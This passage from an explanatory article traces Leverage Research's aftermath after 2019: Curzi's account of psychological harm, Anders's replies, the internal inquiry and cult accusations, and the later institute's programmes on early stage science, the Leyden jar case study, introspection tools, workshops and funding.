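For two years after the collaboration ended, outsiders knew little about these events beyond gossip, partly because of Leverage's rules on sharing information. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, members had to sign an agreement that prohibited them from publishing almost anything, and one received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. Laurenson describes a researcher who used a program to copy files from a Leverage server for her work. The program set off an alert that made her look like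 a hacker, and she left after the resulting dispute.

Leverage Research (2023) says the policies were meant to protect people's privacy and prevent misuse of the research, and that it relaxed them as it came to understand the risks better. Both aims are reasonable for an organisation that keeps notes on its members' innermost beliefs. But rules against sharing dangerous techniques with outsiders can also stop members who have been harmed from seeking outside advice.

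When the collaboration broke up, members received another agreement about what they would share, which seems to have relied more on social pressure than on law. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, later wrote that Anders asked her at least three times to sign it and told her each time that everybody else had. She and at least one other member declined.

### Curzi's essay

In October 2021 Curzi published an essay about her time at Leverage, which began in 2017. She described many months of near-constant terror that others were invading her mind, and months of praying for hours on most nights to get rid of "demons" she felt she had picked up from other members. She called this insane, but also wrote that she had experienced real effects from them. She reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and recognised many of her difficulties in a list of after-effects common among former cult members.

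Curzi blamed both Leverage's techniques and its ideas about itself. In his reply, Anders acknowledged her feeling that these ideas, including his own, had compromised her funding, her ability to rest or take time off, and her freedom to decide how to deal with her own mind. Curzi also wrote that members had held "séances" and that she believed at least one person had suffered a "psychic break" from the work.

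### Anders's replies

Anders first responded in a note on LessWrong, where he called Curzi's essay "basically honest", said it had taken incredible courage to write, and said he did not plan to push back. He then apologised to Curzi directly, writing that something really bad had clearly happened to her and that it was "in some way my fault". He blamed many of the project's bad choices on arrogance, "especially my arrogance". He said the group had dismissed useful conventional advice and, by shutting out society, had made room for "extreme and harmful narratives". He also said he had become "way too stuck in theoryland" to see what might happen to her.

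In his apology, Anders was more specific about his attitudes than his actions, and he did not mention bodywork, the dispute with Crotteau or the exit agreement. He did say he would need time to work out what he had done wrong.

Anders then wrote a letter as Executive Director, offering to reimburse therapy costs for anyone who had been employed by any organisation in the collaboration and promising to publish information about intention research. For people who did not trust Leverage, he named several intermediaries, including Anna Salamon of CFAR and Matt Fallshaw. He also said Leverage would publicly dissociate itself from the rationality community. It is unclear how many people claimed reimbursement.

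On 23 October Anders talked with Salamon on a live stream. They discussed how Leverage and effective altruists had once been friendly but had drifted apart, and the complaint that Leverage was poaching donors. In his first note, Anders had worried that this subject might distract people from what mattered most.

In April 2022, Leverage published the promised paper on intention research, attributing the effects to subtle non-verbal communication, shaped in part by what people expect to happen. This explanation is more plausible than demons, since people who live together, watch one another closely and expect to find hidden meanings will pick up a great deal, some of it accurate. Leverage also acknowledged that the work had caused psychological and psychosomatic harm and worsened social tensions, and discussed the risks of continuing it.

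### The inquiry

Leverage published a report on its internal inquiry the same month. Laurenson says Anders conducted the inquiry, but Fallshaw seems to have done much of the work, since he announced it by email in October 2021 and a reader of the report credited him with it. The inquiry drew on accounts from former members who agreed to take part, but some of those with the worst experiences refused.

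According to Leverage Research's summary of the findings, most people's experience was generally positive, but an estimated three to five of about forty-five had very negative experiences. The summary lists nine factors and seven mistakes that contributed to these. The mistakes included a lack of specific vision, too little central organisation, too little public engagement, too little attention to whether people suited the project, and cultural faults such as disdain for conventional wisdom.

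Three to five people out of forty-five is 7 to 11 per cent. That range probably understates the danger of the late psychology work, because the forty-five included people who had little to do with it. It also counts only people whose experience was very bad overall, so it leaves out anyone who had a breakdown but still thought the years were worthwhile.

Crotteau and Dama took part in the inquiry because they hoped Leverage would hold people accountable, and now say that it "whitewashed" what happened. They have reason to complain. Laurenson quotes the report's conclusion, which attributes many of the bad experiences to the challenges of a complex, emotionally intense project and of psychological self-improvement. The seven mistakes are organisational, and Leverage can admit to all of them without saying who ignored a warning. Neither Crotteau nor Dama feels fully recovered. Dama has panic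 attacks so severe that he cannot drive and has trouble working.

Leverage also became more critical of Curzi's essay. By August 2022 the institute, which Anders still headed, accepted that her negative experiences were genuine but disputed her account "on much of the substance and implication". This position is hard to reconcile with Anders's description of the essay as basically honest, unless he meant only that she was sincere.

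### Former members who disagree

In December 2021 a former member who publishes as Cathleen posted *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, a long history of 2012 to 2019 that covers the early years Curzi missed. She argued that anyone who seriously tries to understand the mind is likely to discover "very strange things along the way". Although she defends the attempt, Leverage Research counts her among the people who had very negative experiences. It also calls her history the most extensive and accurate account published up to then, but Leverage has an obvious interest in preferring the account that defends it, so its praise is not independent confirmation.

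An anonymous former member, prevlev-anon, gave an account that differed from Curzi's. Joe Corabi's defence of Anders is better evidence of Anders's character than of daily life in the psychology teams.

Curzi's colleagues are better placed to contradict her. Several told Laurenson that they supported her but considered parts of her account inaccurate. Some admitted using the word "séance" but said she had misrepresented the activity. A member of her own working group respected her experience but said that many of her specifics were "diametrically opposed" to what had happened. Laurenson also contacted the person most likely to have had the supposed breakdown, who denied it and whose boss remembered them working normally throughout. Laurenson found little evidence of psychotic breaks and noted that nobody claims a professional ever diagnosed one. The missing diagnosis is weaker evidence than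 the denial, since people who treat one another's distress may never see a professional.

These objections weaken what Curzi wrote about other people much more than her account of her own terror, which fits what Barnett and Crotteau describe from different groups.

### Was it a cult?

Curzi's comparison of her symptoms with those of former cult members revived an old accusation that Leverage was like a cult. Someone who had spent a couple of months there in 2014 called it "cultlike" in *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2021. The visitor remembered people working about eighty hours a week, treating Anders as a legendary theorist whose theory had "solved psychology", and planning to become figures like Elon Musk and take over the world. The visitor rated Leverage at about nine on a scale of how far organisations distort their members' sense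 of reality, and rated CFAR, CEA and several other organisations no higher than seven. The visitor had not heard any talk of demons in 2014 or formed a firm impression of psychological harm.

One commenter admitted to being both the critic who attacked Leverage's output in 2018 and anonymoose, who asked in 2019 for the post Anders had promised. The public case against Leverage therefore had fewer independent authors than it seemed, though the commenter said someone else wrote *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* includes Leverage among groups that left people traumatized, and describes it as an institute that became absorbed in the occult and ended up as workplace harassment with New Age elements.

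Former members respond that Leverage had no shared creed. One called it the most diverse place they had ever encountered. In 2012 Anders guessed that only two or three of more than twenty members shared his views on method, and said some thought Connection Theory wasn't worth examining. Crotteau recalls the group repeatedly watching a video called "How to Start a Cult" so they would recognise the signs. Anders also disbanded the collaboration himself, which would be unusual for a cult leader.

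This is a good answer to the charge that Anders dictated what people believed, but a poor one to the complaint about dependence. Members still relied on Leverage for jobs and homes, and some lost touch with people they had known before. Barnett's colleagues tried to choose his friends for him, although nobody suggests that Anders told them to.

### How far to trust Laurenson's history

Much of what is publicly known about these events comes from Laurenson's history of July 2026. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, Laurenson explains that she recorded sixteen one-to-one interviews with Anders and gave him copies. She refused to let anyone in the story see drafts or approve quotations, and hired professional fact-checkers after withdrawing the article from *New York Magazine*. She withdrew it because she felt that any version the magazine published would be subtly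 hostile to Leverage and to a spiritual outlook she shared with its members.

Laurenson was also close to the people she was writing about. From 2021, Anders and others encouraged her to write about Leverage, and former members supported her through a personal crisis. Dama is a close friend of hers, and Crotteau, who is now married to him, is the main witness to the safety dispute. Laurenson also earned a small amount of money from a coaching programme that Crotteau and Barnett founded. She had also had experiences that she identified with intention objects, which may explain why she is more willing than Freeman to entertain them.

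Laurenson received $35,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and expected her costs to be at most $15,000. Jaan Tallinn, Leverage's first large donor, finances the fund, which had also given money to Leverage. Laurenson says that Tallinn had no part in her grant and that, as far as she knows, she has never dealt with him. She disclosed both the funding and her friendships. The friendships may have influenced her more than Tallinn's money did, and her friends' complaints against Anders are prominent in the article.

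The writer David Z. Morris attacked Laurenson's history. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considers it mostly accurate but wrongly weighted. Leverage Research lists Habryka among its opponents and says he privately wanted rationalist funders not to support it, so he had little reason to be generous about the history's accuracy. His distinction between accuracy and weighting is useful because fact-checkers can confirm a date or a quotation but, as Laurenson says, cannot correct a writer's framing. The history is strongest where Anders admits something discreditable, such as his concealed relationship. It is weaker on how common serious harm was, because several important people, including Curzi and David, did not speak to Laurenson for the article.

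## Leverage since 2019 and Anders's present work

After he dissolved the collaboration in June 2019, Anders kept the name Leverage Research for a much smaller and more conventional institute. It dropped the open-ended search for ways to improve the world and studied mainly how new sciences begin. When Hesketh-Rowe announced the change that November, she said Leverage would publish more, work with academics and have outsiders review its research.

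Staff now had defined jobs. Mindy McTeigue, who came from Paradigm, became chief operating officer and helped Anders manage both organisations. Kerry Vaughan ran the research programme on early stage science, and Hesketh-Rowe handled public communication. Hesketh-Rowe (2021) reported in a second post, *Updates from Leverage Research*, that by September 2021 the team had four people, all working remotely. Leverage Research says it adopted standard organisational practices, with much clearer boundaries between work and the rest of life. In early 2022 it also introduced "20% time", borrowed from Google, which lets employees spend a fifth of their hours on projects they choose. Researchers had more freedom of this kind before 2019.

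According to Laurenson, employees no longer live together. This matters more than the job titles because an employee who falls out with Anders may now lose their job without also losing their home.

### The argument for early stage science

Early stage science is research in a field that does not yet have settled theories, instruments or methods. In *Why is Leverage working on psychology?*, a 2019 exchange on the EA Forum, a Leverage researcher described the signs of such a field. Researchers come across strange effects they can't explain and disagree about theory and practice. Their instruments are new, imprecise and hard to share. They make progress even with flawed theories, because better instruments lead to better theories, which lead to better instruments.

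A reader with a background in mathematics, edoarad, asked what the boundaries were. The researcher thought Einstein's relativity probably fell outside them, since it didn't seem to involve improving measurement tools, and excluded Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematics is not science. edoarad objected that mathematicians also try to understand things they lack the language for, and use expert intuition as one of their instruments. The researcher agreed to keep the question in mind and admitted having no precise test. Without one, people can call any disappointing field young, even psychology, which has had laboratories since the nineteenth century.

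Leverage's argument starts from the claim that young fields advance differently from mature ones. A colleague of Vaughan's compared this with the views of Kuhn, whose idea of paradigms had influenced Anders's view of psychology. On the colleague's reading, Kuhn agreed that science goes through phases and that people can learn about them from history. But Kuhn thought the methods of the earliest phase were mysterious and possibly not uniform, so he would not have expected anyone to draw advice from them. Other philosophers, influenced by Karl Popper, doubt that history can show how science should work. Leverage assumed that it can, and planned to defend the rest of its argument.

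Leverage next claims that the popular picture of science comes from mature fields. People imagine Einstein rather than Michael Faraday at his bench or Jane Goodall watching chimpanzees, and think of research as testing theories, often with numbers. Leverage believes funders and researchers share this picture and push the social sciences to copy the methods of established physics and chemistry, so the social sciences skip the exploratory work that physics and chemistry once had to do. If all this is right, a good record of how successful fields began should help new and struggling ones.

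The claim about the social sciences has the least support. Leverage cites papers on psychology's failed replications and on questionable statistics in economics, which are good evidence of problems but don't show much about what caused them. People are also harder to study than magnets because they differ from one another and behave differently when they know someone is watching, so the social sciences might have advanced slowly whatever methods researchers copied.

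Another reader asked whether early stage science still exists, or whether the pattern belongs to the infancy of science as a whole. Vaughan's colleague said the second view was one of the most common alternatives people had suggested, and that Leverage would need to refute it. The study of radiation around 1900 looked like a possible counterexample but was arguably too old, so the colleague hoped to look for one between 1940 and 2000. The five case studies Leverage had completed by January 2023 cover discoveries from about 1600 to 1820, which are too early to settle the question.

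### The Leyden jar

One of those studies concerns the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. On 15 October 1745 Ewald Georg von Kleist hammered a nail through the cork of a small medicine bottle filled with alcohol or water and touched the nail to an electrical machine. According to Chemistry World's *The shocking start to the electrical age*, he saw a "pencil of fire" around the nail, and it lasted while he walked sixty paces holding the bottle. When he touched the nail with his finger, the shock stunned his arm and shoulder. He wrote to academics in Berlin, Halle, Leipzig and Gdańsk, but they all failed to reproduce the effect.

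The likely reason was his other hand, because the jar needs a conductor on each side of the glass. The liquid was the inner conductor and, as the University of Flensburg's *Leyden Jars* explains, the experimenter's hand was the outer one. A large charge can build up inside only if charge can also flow between the outside and the ground, which it did here through Kleist's body. Someone who put the bottle on an insulating stand, as electricians normally did to stop charge leaking away, would have stored very little charge. Kleist could not have learned from any theory of the time that his hand was worth mentioning.

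Pieter van Musschenbroek in Leiden reported the effect independently within months, and others then managed to repeat it. Experimenters soon replaced the hand with a metal coating, and the water with metal filings or foil. They could now store charge until they wanted it, which, according to National MagLab's *Leyden Jars*, allowed previously impossible experiments.

The episode closely fits Leverage's description. People improved the jar before they understood it, and a strict rule against believing anything others can't reproduce would have meant rejecting Kleist's discovery. But the failed replications lasted only months. Once the instructions were good enough, anyone with a bottle and a machine could feel the shock, including people who expected nothing. The jar is about as close as history comes to Anders's floating pill. It supports looking again after a failed replication, but it doesn't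 justify accepting an effect that keeps failing to replicate.

Leverage's published plan also covers only the major discoveries of successful sciences. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced that he had discovered N-rays. Some of his colleagues reported seeing them and others couldn't, and the rays turned out not to exist. For a few months, Blondlot's rays would have looked much like Kleist's bottle to outsiders. The founder of a new field most needs to know how to tell such cases apart, and to learn that, Leverage would have to study failures too.

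The work has value apart from its argument because Leverage's staff transcribed and translated three previously unpublished letters in which Kleist described his early studies. The institute chose electricity partly because it seemed understudied, though C. C. Silva and P. Heering had published a journal article on the Leyden jar's early history in 2018.

The other four studies cover William Gilbert's work on "electricks", materials that attract light objects when rubbed; the reception of Volta's electrophorus, a device for producing charge repeatedly; Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity; and Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery of electromagnetism. Leverage estimated in 2021 that the early history of electricity would need thirteen studies. It is unclear how many it has finished since January 2023. The first five took about three years, so at the same pace the other eight would take about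 five more. Leverage hoped to go on to astronomy, magnetism, chemistry, optics, geology and the life sciences. Academic journals had accepted two essays derived from the case studies, a kind of outside judgement that Leverage 1.0 had rarely sought. One of the journals was *Isis*, a leading journal in the history of science.

### Does the history serve the psychology?

In the 2019 exchange, edoarad also objected that Leverage seemed to have taken up early stage science because of its earlier directions and tools in psychology, and that historical research is so malleable that people can inadvertently use it to argue for almost any conclusion they already favour. If great discoveries began with odd effects, vague theories and instruments that worked only for some people, Leverage's own odd effects, vague theories and unusual instruments start to look respectable.

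The Leverage researcher said this was the right kind of thing to be sceptical about, and agreed that the idea came partly from Leverage's own attempts at psychology. The researcher said it was only a hypothesis, and that Leverage would change or abandon the programme if the pattern didn't hold up. The programme's claims would have to fit the historical cases and make sense as a way of overcoming the obstacles scientists face with new phenomena. Leverage also hoped to advise working scientists and see whether they made more progress.

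Only the last of these answers the objection. A motivated historian can satisfy the other two, since he chooses the cases and judges what makes sense. Advice to scientists could publicly fail, but there is no sign that Leverage has yet run such a test. Until it does, the objection remains a reason to doubt the general lessons, though not the individual histories.

### Exploratory Psychology

The second programme was meant to share the old psychology tools with people outside Leverage. In 2019 Leverage planned to train academics in a couple of them. By September 2021 it had decided to release a "starter pack" to the public, containing belief reporting, which its researchers had developed in 2014, and a basic form of charting. Outsiders could then confirm or refute Leverage's hypotheses. Nearly ten years earlier, critics of Connection Theory had asked for charts of people with no tie to Anders,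 and the release could provide them.

Leverage modelled the pack on the beginnings of two sciences. Peregrinus described experiments with magnets in 1269, and Gilbert described experiments with electricity in 1600. Gilbert's readers could make his main instrument, a light needle on a pivot, and watch it turn towards rubbed amber.

The comparison makes belief reporting look better than it is, because only the person reporting can observe whether a sentence feels true, while two people can watch the same needle. Psychologists had this problem around 1900, when they trained people in laboratories to observe their own minds. Psychologists at different laboratories disagreed about whether all thought involves images and found no way to settle it. Leverage's tools might still be useful if outsiders checked them against something visible, such as whether a habit stops when a chart predicts it will.

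In 2019, the forum commenter casebash asked why better psychology wouldn't mainly improve propaganda and marketing. Leverage replied that better psychology could relieve depression and help people think more clearly, and that Leverage 1.0 had thought hard about the question and concluded that sharing the research would do good. This was a large change from 2012, when fear of misuse led the group to adopt secrecy.

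Hesketh-Rowe was more worried about harm to users. She wrote in September 2021 that people often underestimate the dangers of psychological experiments, and asked anyone hurt by Leverage's tools or similar techniques to get in touch, so that Leverage could publish a list of known harms with the pack. Curzi's essay appeared the next month. Leverage had planned to start testing the pack before the end of 2021 and release it in early 2022, but in January 2023 it still described distribution as a future step. It published a summary of its introspection methods in 2024, but it is unclear whether it ever released the pack or whether any outside researcher has tested the tools.

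### Bottlenecks in Science and Technology

Leverage's third programme, on present-day science, brought together researchers, funders and institution builders to identify what was holding back their fields, whether technical problems, social problems or badly designed institutions. In June 2021 Leverage ran a workshop with José Luis Ricón and Adam Marblestone at the Colorado headquarters of Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company. Thiel, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, gave keynote talks, and researchers presented the bottlenecks in ten fields.

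Hesketh-Rowe credits the workshop with two results. A conversation there led to Impetus Grants, a scheme for quickly funding longevity research, which had received at least $26 million in donations by September 2021. People who met there also helped start a carbon-removal initiative at Activate, an organisation that supports scientists who found companies. Other people raised and spent the $26 million, and they might have met anyway. Even if the workshop deserves only a small share of the credit, it probably had more practical effect than all the case studies up to then. That effect didn't depend on the theory of early stage science, however. Leverage's contribution was to bring the right people together, as it had been with the EA conferences of 2013 and 2014.

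A few months later, some participants held a follow-up event in London with the investment company Prima Materia. Leverage planned another workshop for 2022 and "roadmaps" for progress in various fields, but it is unclear whether it held the workshop or released the roadmaps.

### Money and donors

Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures, gave Leverage $50,000 for the Bottlenecks work in 2021. The grant prompted the anonymous critic to write about the institute's past in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. The critic thought Anders was moving into progress studies, a new movement that investigates why science and technology advance and how to speed them up. Hesketh-Rowe said that Leverage supported the movement but did not plan to get substantially involved, because it wanted to help researchers rather than build public support for progress. Leverage had also received $80,000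 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on the institute.

In 2021 Leverage limited donations to $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations. It wanted a broad base of support, and to grow only as fast as the public came to understand its work. This was a sensible response to its history, because a few technology entrepreneurs had paid for Leverage 1.0 while almost nobody outside the organisation could tell what it was doing.

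But Leverage made an exception for the Thiel Foundation, which in January 2023 was giving $135,000 a year, nearly three times the limit for organisations. Leverage said that both valued responsible scientific advance and "bold, independent action", and that the gift was less than a third of its projected budget. The budget must have been more than $405,000, which is close to the average yearly spending of the nonprofits in Leverage 1.0, which had a far larger staff. The limits made Leverage less dependent on large donors in general, but it still depended more on Thiel than on anyone else. More recent income figures are not publicly established.

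### Anders's present role and views

Anders was founder and Executive Director of Leverage when he appeared on the Futurati podcast in August 2021. Fowler (2021), in *Geoff Anders on knowledge and its role in society*, introduced him as studying subjects from the role of philosophy to the design of research programmes in underdeveloped fields. Intch's *Leverage*, an undated page on a networking site, lists him as founder and CEO. Laurenson confirmed in July 2026 that he still heads the institute. The only other current employee she names is Oliver Carefull, an early member who was away recovering from cancer during the worst of the intention research. Carefull says he returned because his colleagues are exceptional and he thinks Leverage has become a real "learning organization" that keeps changing itself and its staff.

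The institute's public language has become bolder. In January 2023 Leverage described its mission as studying and supporting responsible scientific advance. It warned that the risks of some research, including work on artificial intelligence and experiments that make viruses more dangerous, may outweigh its promise. By 2026 its motto was "forging better futures with revolutionary science". An undated description that Leverage's web developer posted on Webflow goes further. It portrays mainstream scientific institutions as in decline and Leverage as leading an independent effort to revitalise science by building and supporting "revolutionary research teams" inside and outside universities.

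"Revolutionary" is an odd word for the work Leverage described in 2019, since Anders thought psychology had no paradigm to overthrow. But Leverage's researchers thought their ideas might also apply to established fields in crisis, so the new motto may reflect a wider programme. Leverage may also have chosen the word simply because it is better advertising than "early stage".

Hesketh-Rowe, who introduced the labels Leverage 1.0 and 2.0, came to regret that they separated the present institute too sharply from the old one. Anders seems to see even less of a break, and recently told Laurenson that he is still following his original plan. His institute's work makes that believable, because he decided long ago that somebody would have to found psychology as a science, and he has spent much of the time since 2019 studying how people founded other sciences.
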